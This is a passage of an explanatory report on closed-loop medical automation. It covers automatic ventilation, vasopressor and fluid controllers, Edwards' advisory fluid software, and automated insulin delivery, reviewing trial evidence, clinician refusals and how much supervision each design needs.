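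In 26 of those 54 cases, the reason was the patient's breathing: very strong efforts, breaths out of step with the machine, or an abnormal rhythm. Other patients had an unstable circulation, severe acidosis, a collapsed lung or only one working lung. Two cases involved sensor problems, and in two more the patient needed settings the mode could not provide. The mode delivers at most 200 ml per minute for each kilogram of predicted weight, or 12 litres a minute at 60 kg, and a patient with severe acidosis may need more. Katayama and colleagues think switching to another mode is the right decision in such cases.

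Inexperience played a smaller part. The unit's rules let doctors unfamiliar with the mode turn it off until a colleague arrived, and they did so for nine of the patients the unit otherwise managed with it. Dislike of automation is not on the list, though doctors might not write that in a medical record.

The doctors were also selective about which parts of the mode they used. They let the software control the volume of air per minute in every patient and the oxygen percentage in 86% of patients, but PEEP in only 14%. Von Platen and colleagues explain that PEEP is hard to choose correctly even by hand, and that oxygen saturation, which the software relies on, is not a reliable sign that the level is right. The doctors delegated the settings that the sensors could support and usually kept control of the one that they could not, which looks more like calibrated trust than general distrust of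 automation.

Other studies report very high use. Patients in ACTiVE's automatic group spent a median of 96% of their time on the ventilator in the assigned mode, and *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients* reports 95%. One of the feasibility study's researchers was head of research at Hamilton Medical, and another later took a part-time job there. Both figures come from units that had chosen to study the mode, so they show that staff can keep it on for most patients but not whether staff elsewhere would want to.

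### Distrust or a fair reading

It is unclear how limited the mode's use is. The ACTiVE protocol describes both automatic and conventional ventilation as widely used in standard care, while Katayama and colleagues wrote two years earlier that few hospitals had experience with INTELLiVENT-ASV. The two groups work in different countries, and neither gives a count. Hamilton Medical includes the mode as standard on one ventilator and sells it as an option on five others, so many hospitals that own one of those five may never have bought the software.

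Some non-use is surely due to unfamiliarity, as von Platen and colleagues suggested. But a well-informed doctor could have declined the mode in 2020 without distrusting the machine, because eight small trials had found no benefit to patients, and could decline it now because a large trial has found none either. Hamilton Medical advertises that the mode turns its user "from a knob-turner into a supervisor", but a unit whose nurses already adjust ventilators well has little to gain from that change unless it saves them time.

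The same evidence supports a doctor who uses the system. ACTiVE found no sign of extra deaths or complications, and the oxygen results somewhat favoured the system. A unit that is short of nurses could reasonably use it to reduce manual adjustments, even if outcomes are only equal, provided staff monitor the alarms.

The Bottom Line suggests that automatic ventilation might do better in places with fewer staff and less expertise than the Dutch and Swiss units. This is the most promising argument for the technology, because a machine can add more where manual care is worse. But the Japanese figures weaken it, since the mode was enough for 94% of patients after planned surgery but only 35% of those with the worst oxygen levels. Staff had to take over mainly for the patients who were hardest to ventilate, which is the arrangement Bainbridge warned about. A hospital without ventilation experts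 could use the software for its easier patients but would still need an expert for the rest.

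## Fluids and blood pressure: systems that advise and systems that act

Clinicians raise falling blood pressure mainly with intravenous fluid or with a vasopressor, a drug such as norepinephrine that narrows the blood vessels. Researchers have built systems that give one or the other without a clinician's approval. A company bought one of the fluid systems and turned it into an advisory system. Closely related algorithms therefore exist at two levels of automation, which makes it easier to see the drawbacks and possible benefits of requiring approval.

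### Pressure, flow and fluid

Blood pressure depends on how much blood the heart pumps and how strongly the vessels resist the flow. Chalumuri, Arabidarrehdor and colleagues (2024), in *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response*, write this as

mean arterial pressure = heart rate × stroke volume × resistance

where stroke volume is the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat. The first two terms multiplied together give the flow. If the flow is 5 litres a minute and the resistance is 14 mmHg per litre per minute, the pressure is 70 mmHg.

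A vasopressor raises the resistance. Fluid raises the stroke volume, but only if the heart has room to fill further. Otherwise, the extra fluid barely increases the flow and can end up in the lungs and other tissues. To predict whether fluid will help, the fluid systems measure how much the stroke volume or the pulse varies with each breath from the ventilator, because an underfilled heart is more sensitive to the changing pressure in the chest. According to *Haemodynamic monitoring and management in patients having noncardiac surgery*, this sign is unreliable if the patient has an irregular heartbeat, breathes unaided, receives small breaths, has high pressure in the abdomen or has an open chest.

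### Trials of automatic vasopressors

According to *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018*, Rinehart and coworkers tested the best-studied vasopressor controller on 250 simulated cases. The controller kept blood pressure within 5 mmHg of its 70 mmHg target 99.5% of the time when the simulated patient was stable and 88.6% of the time when the pressure was variable.

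In *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026) found six randomised trials in adults, excluding caesarean deliveries, with a total of 215 patients.

| Patients | Automatic / manual | What the trial measured | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Septic shock, coming off norepinephrine (2008) | 19 / 20 | Time until the drug stopped | Until it stopped or the patient died |
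| Abdominal surgery (2021) | 15 / 15 | Time more than 10% below the patient's baseline pressure | The operation |
| Abdominal or orthopaedic surgery, with computer-assisted fluid as well (2021) | 19 / 19 | Time more than 10% below baseline | The operation |
| After heart surgery (2022) | 20 / 17 | Time below 65 mmHg | 2 hours |
| After high-risk abdominal surgery (2024) | 27 / 26 | Time at 80–90 mmHg, below 80 and below 65 | 2 hours |
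| Severe brain injury (2024) | 6 / 12 | Time within 5 mmHg of the goal | 4 hours |

Each of the five trials since 2021 has Joosten or Rinehart as an author, so there is little independent confirmation. In the five trials combined, automatic control increased the time at the target pressure by 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 47) and reduced the time with low pressure by 18 points (8 to 29). Over two hours, that is about 41 more minutes at the target and 22 fewer minutes of low pressure. This improvement over manual control is bigger than any anaesthesia or ventilation system achieved in the larger trials.

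The trials defined "low pressure" quite differently. For a patient whose baseline is 95 mmHg, the two trials during surgery counted any reading below 85.5 mmHg as low, though many anaesthetists would leave such a reading untreated. The heart surgery trial counted only readings below 65 mmHg. The pooled figure of 18 points therefore mixes harmless dips with dangerous ones.

Trials have not shown that automatic control improves patient outcomes. Low blood pressure is associated with kidney and heart injury, but the trials found no significant difference in complications or length of intensive care stay. For example, after high-risk abdominal surgery, the median stay was 68 hours with automatic control and 86 hours with manual control (p = 0.52). The risk ratio for major complications was 0.73, with an interval from 0.15 to 3.44, which is compatible with anything from preventing most of them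 to more than tripling them. A trial would need about 900 patients in each group to reliably detect a fall in the complication rate from 20% to 15%.

*Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* reports the most striking result, from the septic shock trial. Patients stayed on norepinephrine for a median of 28.5 hours with a fuzzy-logic controller and 57.5 hours when doctors controlled the dose. The paper describes this time as the duration of shock. But the controller also determined when the drug was reduced, so the difference may partly reflect doctors weaning patients more slowly than necessary. Patients in the automatic group had a median of 3 days out of intensive care in the first 28, against 7 in the manual group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

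Automatic fluid systems have a similar record. Gricourt, Prin Derre and colleagues (2022), in *A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy*, summarise earlier studies in which patients treated with these systems spent more time with a well-filled heart but did not have fewer complications or shorter hospital stays.

### Assisted fluid management

Assisted fluid management (AFM) is software from the American company Edwards Lifesciences. It runs on the company's patient monitor and uses a sensor connected to a catheter in the wrist artery. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* traces AFM to a fully automatic system for giving fluid during major surgery, which Edwards bought in 2014.

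Anaesthetists often don't follow protocols for giving fluid according to stroke volume. *Closed-loop assisted versus manual goal-directed fluid therapy during high-risk abdominal surgery* reports that compliance is often no higher than 50%, even in studies, and attributes this to the constant attention such protocols demand.

Innolitics' *Acumen Assisted Fluid Management (AFM) Software Feature* (2020), a reprint of FDA's decision summary with an added abstract, describes how the software works. The software continuously predicts how much a dose of fluid would raise the patient's stroke volume, using data from other patients and this patient's response to earlier doses. If the predicted rise is large enough, the monitor displays a message suggesting a dose. The software can also suggest a smaller "test bolus" (a bolus is a single dose given over a few minutes). An anaesthetist who agrees gives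 the fluid in the usual way and enters the volume and the start and stop times.

When a system only advises, the anaesthetist has to give the fluid and estimate how much has left the bag. Edwards simulated the effect of errors in that estimate. They were more likely to suppress a warranted suggestion than to produce an unwarranted one, which happened rarely.

AFM is unsuitable for patients with persistent atrial fibrillation, acute heart failure or several kinds of valve disease, and for liver, brain and open-chest operations. It also requires the ventilator to deliver breaths of at least 8 ml/kg, the top of the range that the ACTiVE trial used in intensive care. These limits mostly come from the signal AFM uses, so an automatic version would need them too.

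The FDA authorised AFM for sale in the United States on 13 November 2020. The main study had 330 patients and no comparison group. When clinicians accepted a suggestion, stroke volume rose by the desired amount, as the software had predicted, 66.1% of the time, or 60.5% for test doses. That may be better than unaided judgement, since Gricourt and colleagues cite work putting doctors' ability to predict the response at about 50%, but the study did not compare the two. It also could not measure how patients would have responded to the doses that clinicians declined.

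FDA (2024) cleared an update that checks each suggestion a second time and may relabel a test-dose suggestion as a full one, or the reverse. Edwards tested it on stored data from 307 patients in the earlier American study. The number and timing of the suggestions stayed the same, but more of the full suggestions led to a rise in stroke volume. Relabelling would achieve little in a machine that acts by itself, but it is more useful to an anaesthetist, who can consider the strength of a suggestion when deciding whether to interrupt other work.

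It is not yet known whether AFM improves recovery. *Investigating the effectiveness of an intraoperative decision support guided fluid therapy intervention* describes an international trial that compares AFM with each hospital's usual care. Every patient in the AFM group also gets an advanced monitor, which some of the hospitals do not routinely use, so a good result could come partly from the monitor.

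### How often clinicians refuse

According to Innolitics, clinicians declined or discarded about 50% of the suggestions in the 330-patient study. The figure does not separate suggestions refused on medical grounds from those set aside for other reasons, such as being busy. Even so, the software was meant to help anaesthetists improve on 50% compliance with a protocol, and clinicians accepted its suggestions at close to that same rate.

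Gricourt and colleagues recorded why anaesthesiologists refused doses proposed by an automatic fluid system. They required a senior anaesthesiologist to approve every dose the system proposed for patients having major abdominal surgery at two French hospitals. The system proposed 205 doses of 100 ml, and the anaesthesiologists accepted 165 (80%). They refused 26 because the signal was invalid, for example when the heartbeat had become irregular or the surgery was disturbing the measurement. They refused the other 14 because valid readings did not suggest that the patient needed fluid. Five patients also each received one dose that the system had not proposed.

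An expert committee stopped the study after 19 patients. Under the study plan, the anaesthesiologists had to accept at least 95% of proposals in at least 17 of those patients, but they did so in only 11. This threshold was harsh because a typical patient had nine proposals, so a single refusal brought agreement down to 89%. In three of the first five patients, the anaesthesiologists refused 38–47% of proposals, which Gricourt and colleagues attribute to inexperience with the system.

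The study also treated the anaesthesiologist's judgement as the gold standard. If doctors correctly predict the response to fluid only about half the time, some of the 14 refusals based on valid readings may have been mistakes. The 26 refusals for bad signals are the study's strongest evidence for keeping a person in the loop, because an irregular heartbeat invalidates the calculation, but better software could detect many of those cases too.

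### One fall in pressure under each design

Suppose an anaesthetised patient's blood pressure drops from 72 to 62 mmHg while the anaesthetist is replacing a blocked drip. The timings are illustrative, except where a source gives them.

| | Automatic vasopressor | Automatic fluid | AFM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who notices first | The controller | The controller, if the signal suggests that fluid would help | The software, on the same condition |
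| Who decides | The controller | The controller | The anaesthetist |
| Treatment starts | Within seconds | Within seconds | After 2 or 3 minutes, or whenever the anaesthetist is free |
| First dose | A higher drug rate, adjusted continually | 100 ml over 6 minutes | For example, 250 ml over 3 minutes |

If the anaesthetic has relaxed the blood vessels, a vasopressor is probably the right treatment, and the automatic system corrects the pressure before the anaesthetist has finished with the drip. AFM may give no alert, because it is designed to identify patients who would respond to fluid and does not recommend vasopressors. The anaesthetist then has to rely on the ordinary low-pressure alarm.

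Suppose the patient is bleeding into the abdomen, where the surgeon can't see it. The vasopressor controller can mask the bleeding. If the flow falls from 5 to 4 litres a minute, the controller can restore the pressure to 70 by raising the resistance from 14 to 17.5 (4 × 17.5 = 70), but the organs still get a fifth less blood. An anaesthetist giving the drug by hand could make the same mistake, but would at least know how many times they had turned the rate up.

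An automatic fluid system treats the missing volume more directly, but it may be too slow. The French system gave fluid at 1,000 ml an hour, or about 17 ml a minute, while a patient who loses 2 litres in 20 minutes is losing 100 ml a minute. The patient's pressure would keep falling, which would at least make the problem obvious. Salt solution also carries no red cells and does not help blood to clot, so this patient needs a transfusion and a surgeon to look for the bleeding. In *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation*, Gholami, Haddad and colleagues (2021) argue that a system should call the clinician to take over whenever fluid does not have the expected effect. Three of the four authors have stock or stock options in a company developing such systems, but the advice is sensible and does not particularly favour the company's product.

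With AFM, the anaesthetist has a reason to think before each dose. They may have noticed the suction bottle filling, or remember that the surgeon was working near a large vein, and ask the surgeon to check for bleeding. If they accept every suggestion without thinking, the patient still gets salt solution, as with the automatic system, but later. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* notes that AFM's algorithm and response time were not designed for severe bleeding.

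AFM has one safeguard that does not depend on anyone judging individual doses. The anaesthetist must enter the most fluid they expect to give before the software makes any suggestions. It asks them to reconsider when the total comes within 500 ml of that limit. If the total exceeds the limit, it stops making suggestions until they raise the limit or end the session. With a limit of 2,000 ml and doses of 250 ml, the first warning would come after six doses, or 1,500 ml. Edwards added this safeguard to prevent fluid overload, but the warning would also prompt an anaesthetist to ask where the fluid had gone. An automatic system could have the same limit.

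### A simulated haemorrhage

The delay in human treatment can be considerable. In *Fluid resuscitation based on dynamic predictors of fluid responsiveness*, Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues (2011) asked 20 anaesthesiology residents and faculty to treat a simulated patient who lost 2 litres of blood in 20 minutes. A week later the participants repeated the case, but the researchers secretly ignored their fluid orders and let an automatic system give the fluid. The participants still controlled the vasopressors. The researchers also ran the case 20 times with the system alone and 20 times with no treatment.

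The automatic system started treatment significantly earlier. According to the fuller report, *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system based on dynamic predictors*, it also gave more fluid and kept blood flow higher and steadier. The algorithm depends on a signal that was clean in the simulator but might not be during a real haemorrhage in surgery.

This experiment tested speed rather than supervision. The participants did not know that a machine was treating the patient, so they could not watch it, question it or take over. The reported scenario also did not include a failed sensor or pump for them to find. Testing how many faults supervisors miss would require telling them about the machine and then introducing faults. Chalumuri and colleagues, who include FDA scientists, mention the worry that closed-loop devices give staff a false sense of security, but in that paper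 they tested a mathematical model, not staff.

### Why the fluid system became an adviser

Other fluid systems have taken a similar path to AFM. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* describes Burn Navigator, a commercial advisory system that recommends hourly fluid rates for people with severe burns. Its US Army developers also built a fully automatic version, but nobody has commercialised it. A University of Maryland team developing an automatic system for bleeding patients told the reviewers that it also planned to move eventually to decision support. These examples show a preference for advice among developers of fluid systems. They do not establish that advisory systems reached the market first for blood pressure generally, because the review excluded systems that control only vasopressors.

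Regulation is an obvious explanation. FDA's order in the Federal Register (2024) puts AFM in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and defines this type of device as "not intended to independently direct therapy". According to FDA's summary, a software fault would probably cause only minor injury because the clinician can also check the patient's other vital signs. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a machine that acts before anyone checks those signs. Later advisory systems of the same type can use AFM as a precedent and take a shorter route to market, but a fully automatic system would not fit the definition.

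However, *Journal of Clinical Monitoring and Computing end of year summary 2019* already describes AFM as commercially available in its account of a feasibility study with 46 patients. Edwards was apparently selling the advisory form elsewhere before FDA ruled on it. The company may have been planning for American approval all along, but as far as the published record shows, FDA did not force it to choose an advisory system by rejecting an automatic one.

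Commercial convenience may have mattered as much. Edwards sells monitors and sensors, and advisory software makes both more useful without having to control a pump. An automatic system needs a pump that accepts commands from the software, and someone has to take responsibility for the combined system. The Army's automatic burn system used a pump that the FDA had not cleared.

Liability could also have favoured an advisory design, since AFM's labelling leaves every decision to the clinician, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced Edwards. Evidence about what clinicians want is also indirect. The 2019 summary lists staff scepticism, workload and the cost of monitors among the obstacles to fluid protocols. Sceptical clinicians might accept a suggestion more readily than an automatic infusion, but busy anaesthetists might prefer the automatic infusion because AFM adds prompts to read,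 doses to give and volumes to type in.

### When consent is worth the delay

FDA lists the risks of AFM as delayed treatment, and wrong treatment or fluid overload from relying too much on its suggestions. Because of the second risk, requiring a clinician's approval offers less protection than it appears to. An anaesthetist who has accepted twenty good suggestions may approve the next one without checking the signal, a form of automation bias. The refusal rates suggest that this was not the main problem in the studies so far, but researchers were recording the clinicians' decisions, and the French anaesthesiologists had instructions to check every dose. Clinicians might behave differently over several years of routine use.

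Requiring a clinician to approve each dose makes more sense for fluid than for vasopressors. A patient might need nine doses of fluid in an operation, so thinking about each for a minute takes nine minutes. Excess fluid is hard to remove, and the anaesthetist often knows something relevant about the patient's bleeding or heart. A vasopressor may need small changes every minute, and the effect of norepinephrine fades within minutes when the dose is reduced. Asking clinicians to approve each change would recreate the manual work and add a delay, and they would soon approve changes without thinking or switch the system off.

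For vasopressors, it would be more useful to let the system adjust the drug freely up to a certain rate and then require the anaesthetist to say why the patient needs more. In the bleeding example, the question would come while the pressure still looked normal. Gricourt and colleagues similarly suggest that, for fluid, the anaesthetist should not have to check every dose, but should stop the system when the signal is invalid or the risk of overload is too high. This requires less attention, but the anaesthetist has to notice the problem without a prompt.

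Little direct evidence shows which of these arrangements is better. *Closed-loop- and decision-assist-guided fluid therapy of human hemorrhage* compared advice with automatic action in the same seven people, but they were healthy volunteers who underwent controlled bleeding in a laboratory. A useful trial would give anaesthetists the same algorithm in both forms during real operations, and record how long patients waited for treatment and how often anaesthetists were right to refuse the algorithm's advice.

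## Automated insulin delivery at home and in hospital

People with type 1 diabetes who use automated insulin delivery at home supervise it themselves, or a parent does so for a young child, whereas clinicians were the supervisors in the earlier cases. By May 2026, 73% of children with the disease in England and Wales used such a system, according to Diabetes Times' *World-first NHS artificial pancreas rollout helps children with diabetes* (2026). Intensive care researchers have tested similar systems that need even less human input, but there is little evidence that hospitals use them routinely.

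In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells. The person has to supply it day and night, by injection or pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart over the years. Too much can lower glucose enough within an hour or two to cause confusion, a seizure or unconsciousness.

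### Why users still announce meals

A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells and sends the reading to a pump or phone. An algorithm calculates how much insulin the person needs, and the pump delivers it under the skin through a thin tube. *Current Diabetes Technology* describes how Medtronic's MiniMed 670G adjusts the background supply of insulin every five minutes. The system can also stop the supply up to 30 minutes before glucose would reach a preset low value.

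Meals are harder to automate. In an invented but realistic example, a person eats 60 g of carbohydrate and needs 6 units of insulin to cover it, one for every 10 g, while their background rate is 1 unit an hour. If the algorithm tripled that rate as soon as glucose began to rise, the extra insulin would take three hours to add up to 6 units. Insulin under the skin also needs an hour or so to reach its full effect, by which time most of the sugar from the meal is already in the blood. A more aggressive algorithm could give a large dose at the first sign of a rise, but it would sometimes be wrong, and the insulin cannot be removed. The pump can withhold further insulin when glucose is falling, but the user has to eat sugar to raise it.

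Most systems are therefore "hybrid". *Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use* explains that the user tells the device when they are eating carbohydrate, so that the pump can give a dose at the right time. The level of automation varies over the day because the system acts at night without asking the user for approval but relies on them to count carbohydrate at meals.

Fully automatic control is possible for some people who eat normally. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. Each spent 20 days on a fully automatic system and 20 on their usual insulin. Glucose was between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/l for 52.8% of the time on the automatic system and 37.7% on usual treatment. One person had severe hypoglycaemia during the automatic period, while the algorithm was not running.

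### What the trials found

Time in range is usually the share of time that glucose stays between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/l. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports the main approval trial of the 780G, a newer Medtronic system. The trial compared results for the same adolescents and adults during a run-in period and the study phase. Time in range rose by 5.7 percentage points overall, or 82 minutes a day, with gains of 10.4 points in adolescents and 4.2 in adults. In more than 20,000 days of follow-up, nobody developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by too little insulin. The only severe episode of low glucose happened during the run-in.

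That design had no separate control group, so some of the gain could have come from the extra attention that people get in a trial. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, a randomised trial of a different hybrid system, is better evidence. For 12 weeks, children, adolescents and adults used either the hybrid system or a pump and sensor without automatic control. The hybrid group spent 10.8 percentage points more time in range, about two hours and 35 minutes a day, and had a lower risk of low glucose. Because both groups had a pump and a sensor, the algorithm probably caused most of the improvement. The benefit was larger overnight, when meals and exercise did not interfere.

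Many more trials followed. In November, Marc Atkin, a diabetes specialist who advises NHS England, summarised a meta-analysis of them in a presentation, *National Update on Hybrid Closed Loop* (Atkin, 2025). Compared with ordinary pump therapy, hybrid systems lowered HbA1c by 0.7 percentage points in 20 randomised trials. More advanced systems, which also give extra doses automatically to correct high glucose, lowered it by 1 point in 25 trials. HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months.

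HbA1c is still a process measure, but doctors have much better reasons to care about it than about an extra half-hour in the target bispectral index range. It is firmly linked to long-term blood vessel damage, which England's treatment target of 48 mmol/mol (6.5%) is meant to limit. Patients and health services can therefore reasonably treat a lower HbA1c as a benefit without waiting twenty years to see whether fewer people go blind.

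### England's decision to pay

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides what the health service in England must fund, approved hybrid systems in December 2023. According to NHS England's *NHS rolls out artificial pancreas in world first move* (2024), NICE recommended them for people with type 1 diabetes who were under 18, were pregnant, or had an HbA1c of 58 mmol/mol (7.5%) or higher. A five-year rollout began in April 2024.

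The national money started small. NHS England's *Thousands more people with type 1 diabetes to get artificial pancreas* (2024) announced price agreements with suppliers and £14.1 million for the first year. By 2025/26, Atkin reports, the annual sum was £59.5 million, and national funding covered 75% of the extra cost of providing the systems. An HSJ discussion sponsored by the pump maker Insulet puts the five-year promise at £440 million. Atkin's figures for England show how use grew:

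| Share of people with type 1 diabetes using a hybrid system | 2023/24 | End of 2024/25 | Mid-2025/26, provisional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 19 | 36% | 62% | 70% |
| Adults | 4.4% | 9.7% | 11% |

By May 2026, use across all ages in England had reached 18%, according to Diabetes Times.

Diabetes Times reports that, over the same period, median HbA1c in children and young people fell from 58 to 55.5 mmol/mol. The share admitted to hospital with ketoacidosis after their initial diagnosis fell from 0.8% to 0.4%. These are national trends without a control group, and other care may have improved too, but the fall in HbA1c is what one would expect from the randomised trials.

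RCPCH's *NPDA 2024/25 results at a glance* (2026), from the national audit of children's diabetes care, found that children from ethnic minorities and deprived areas were less likely to use diabetes technology. Atkin's analysis, which covered only hybrid systems, found a minimal difference by deprivation and some difference by ethnicity. The gap may therefore be narrower for hybrid systems than it was for earlier devices, an interpretation Atkin shares.

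### Why people gave up on the MiniMed 670G

People who buy an automated insulin delivery system may not keep using it. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* traces hybrid systems to a European project that started in 2000, but the United States did not approve the first commercial one, the 670G, until September 2016. It used a proportional-integral-derivative controller, and its automatic setting was called Auto Mode. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* reports that in its pivotal trial, time in range rose by 5.0 percentage points in adults and 6.8 in adolescents. Time with low glucose fell by 43 minutes a day in adults and 22 in adolescents.

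Even so, many people stopped using Auto Mode. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, followed 79 patients aged 9 to 61 at Stanford University. Almost everyone started Auto Mode successfully, but at least 28% had stopped by three months, 34% by six months and 33% at a year, so most of those who kept using it through the first few months continued.

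Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) reports similar results from a study by Cari Berget and colleagues in Colorado, which followed 92 children and young adults with an average age of 16. Participants spent 65.5% of their time in Auto Mode in the first month, but this fell to 51.2% by the sixth. By then, 28 of them (30%) had stopped using it entirely.

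People's reasons for stopping had little to do with the algorithm's dosing decisions. Of the 26 people in Lal's study who had stopped by one year, 16 blamed problems with the sensor, three had trouble getting supplies, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports. Only three cited fear of low glucose, the reason closest to distrust of the algorithm. In Colorado, 21 of the 28 who gave up Auto Mode also stopped wearing the sensor, so many of these young people had apparently tired of the equipment as a whole.

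The sensor created a lot of work for users. They had to prick a finger and enter the result at least every 12 hours, and again whenever the pump prompted them, so that the system could correct the sensor's readings. *Closed-loop systems*, a review of users' experiences, lists sensor error alerts, calibrations, finger-pricks and too many alarms among the main reasons users stopped.

Forced exits from automatic control made this worse. If a Medtronic system of this type lacks a reliable reading, it enters a fallback mode called Safe Basal and gives insulin at a fixed, cautious rate. If the user does not fix the problem in time, the system leaves automatic control and the user has to take over. A teenager who sleeps through a calibration request can wake up to an alarm and a pump that no longer adjusts insulin automatically. People who are too busy or tired to do the finger-pricks for calibration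 are the first to lose automatic control.

*The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* describes preliminary evidence of this pattern. People who began with a higher HbA1c used the algorithm less, possibly because keeping it going felt like too much work. They also had the most to gain, since in Colorado HbA1c fell most among those who started with high levels.

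For the Colorado group as a whole, time in range rose from 50.7% to 56.9%, a gain of about an hour and a half a day. But the researchers saw no change in participants' fear of low glucose or their distress about diabetes. A patient could reasonably decide that the extra time in range was not worth more alarms and finger-pricks if they would worry just as much.

### What later systems changed

*New closed-loop insulin systems* describes the main changes in the 780G, which lets users adjust the glucose target and gives correction doses automatically. In a direct comparison with the 670G in adolescents and young adults, the 780G kept glucose in range for longer, with a similar amount of low glucose and fewer alerts.

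People seem to have kept using automatic control. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* covers 4,120 users, who spent an average of 94% of their time in it. They left it about 0.9 times a week, slightly more often by choice than because the system forced them out. In the pivotal trial, users left it 1.2 times a week, and about a quarter of those exits happened overnight, or about one disturbed night every three weeks.

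Data from active users can miss people who have already stopped using the device. *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* followed people from the day they started a competing system, the Omnipod 5, and its results are more reassuring. Nine people stopped within 12 months, out of roughly 100, a total estimated here from the reported event rates. That is a far smaller share than the third who had stopped using the 670G's Auto Mode, though the patients and clinics were different.

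In *The results of ProHCL*, Griffin, Hagan and colleagues (2026) surveyed people from NHS England's pilot of hybrid systems, and 54.4% reported a greater burden from alarms. Yet in the 12-month results from adults in the same pilot, which Atkin summarises, 94.5% said the system had improved their quality of life, and the adults' average HbA1c had fallen by 1.4 percentage points. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, since the pilot took people whose HbA1c was high to begin with, but patients would have seen their own numbers improve. They apparently tolerated the alarms because they felt the system was helping them.

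### Systems that patients built themselves

Some people with diabetes set up their own automated insulin delivery rather than wait for a manufacturer to offer it. Loop is free software that users build from public source code and install on a phone, which then controls a commercial insulin pump. People used it for years without a regulator's approval or a company to contact when something went wrong.

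*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed about 560 users for six months. Fifteen (3%) were known to have stopped using Loop. Another 62 stopped sending data, so the true figure could be as high as 14%, still less than half the rate for the 670G. Those who kept sending data wore their sensors a median of 96% of the time, and Loop adjusted their insulin for at least 83% of it. Connection and communication problems made up 27% of the issues users reported.

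Loop gives its users unusually good access to what Lee and See call process information. They can read the code, or at least follow other people's arguments about it, and change the settings. Someone whose glucose drops too far after every correction can make the corrections gentler and see within a few days whether that helped. This seems a good way to reach calibrated trust, because the user learns where the system goes wrong as well as how often it is right.

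But the low dropout rate is weak evidence that inspection produced the trust. People willing to compile their own medical software are confident and persistent, and might have stuck with almost any system. Users of the 780G cannot read its code, yet they also stay in automatic control nearly all the time. If inspecting the algorithm were essential, we would expect many of them to give up.

Being able to adjust the system may matter more, since the 780G allows some adjustment. Its users spent half their time with the glucose target set to 5.6 mmol/l (100 mg/dl) and most of the rest with it set to one of two higher levels. They could also change the algorithm's setting for how long a dose of insulin keeps working, which affects how readily it gives more. None of these studies randomly assigned people to adjustable and fixed versions of the same system, so it is hard to say how much being able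 to adjust the settings contributed to users' loyalty.

Loop is stronger evidence that people wanted automation. Its users took on extra work and risk to get a system they had to assemble themselves, and most of them kept using it.

### Automatic glucose control in intensive care

Critically ill patients often have high glucose even if they do not have diabetes. In an ordinary intensive care unit, a nurse measures it and sets an insulin pump according to a chart. *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements* (Leelarathna, English and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a system that replaces the chart. The analysis included 24 patients at a neurosciences unit in Cambridge, half treated with automatic control and half with the unit's usual protocol for up to 48 hours.

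A laptop ran a model predictive controller, which calculated a new dose every five minutes. The controller was given the patient's weight and updated its model of the patient as readings came in. It ran two pumps, one for insulin and one for a sugar solution, so unlike a home system, it could raise glucose as well as lower it. Half of the automatic group received some sugar, usually less than 10 g a day.

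Nobody had to enter food intake into the algorithm. These patients received liquid feed through a tube, with about 7 g of carbohydrate an hour in the automatic group. Glucose rises much more slowly with this feed than after a 60 g meal, so the sensor's lag of about 15 minutes matters less. Patients on a general ward mostly eat meals, so the result does not directly apply to them.

| Median results over 48 hours | Automatic | Usual protocol |
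| --- | --- | --- |
| Time at 6.0–8.0 mmol/l (the main result) | 54.3% | 18.5% |
| Time at 4.0–10.0 mmol/l | 93.3% | 73.2% |
| Time above 10.0 mmol/l | 6.7% | 26.8% |
| Time below 4.0 mmol/l | 0% | 0% |

The main result exaggerates the automatic system's advantage because the nurses were following a protocol that aimed for 7 to 10 mmol/l, not 6 to 8. The range of 4 to 10 is fairer because it includes both targets. In that range, the automatic system's advantage is still large, at 20 percentage points, or nearly five hours a day. Leelarathna and colleagues acknowledge that the usual protocol performed poorly and attribute this to fear of low glucose.

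The trial was far too small and short to detect a difference in deaths or infections. Researchers also disagreed about whether tighter control would help these patients at all. Leelarathna and colleagues describe earlier trials of how far to lower glucose in critical illness as conflicting, and note that low glucose may have cancelled out the benefits. They point out that a system that reliably avoids lows could help settle the dispute, because researchers could test a glucose target without the results being confounded by patients who missed it.

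The labour saving was also uncertain. To keep the sensor accurate, the algorithm required a blood measurement about every two and a half hours on the first day and every three and a half on the second. Leelarathna and colleagues consider this comparable to nurses' existing workload. The nurse would no longer set the insulin rate but would take blood about as often as before. A separate research nurse handled all the study's activities, so the trial did not show how the system would fit into an ordinary shift.

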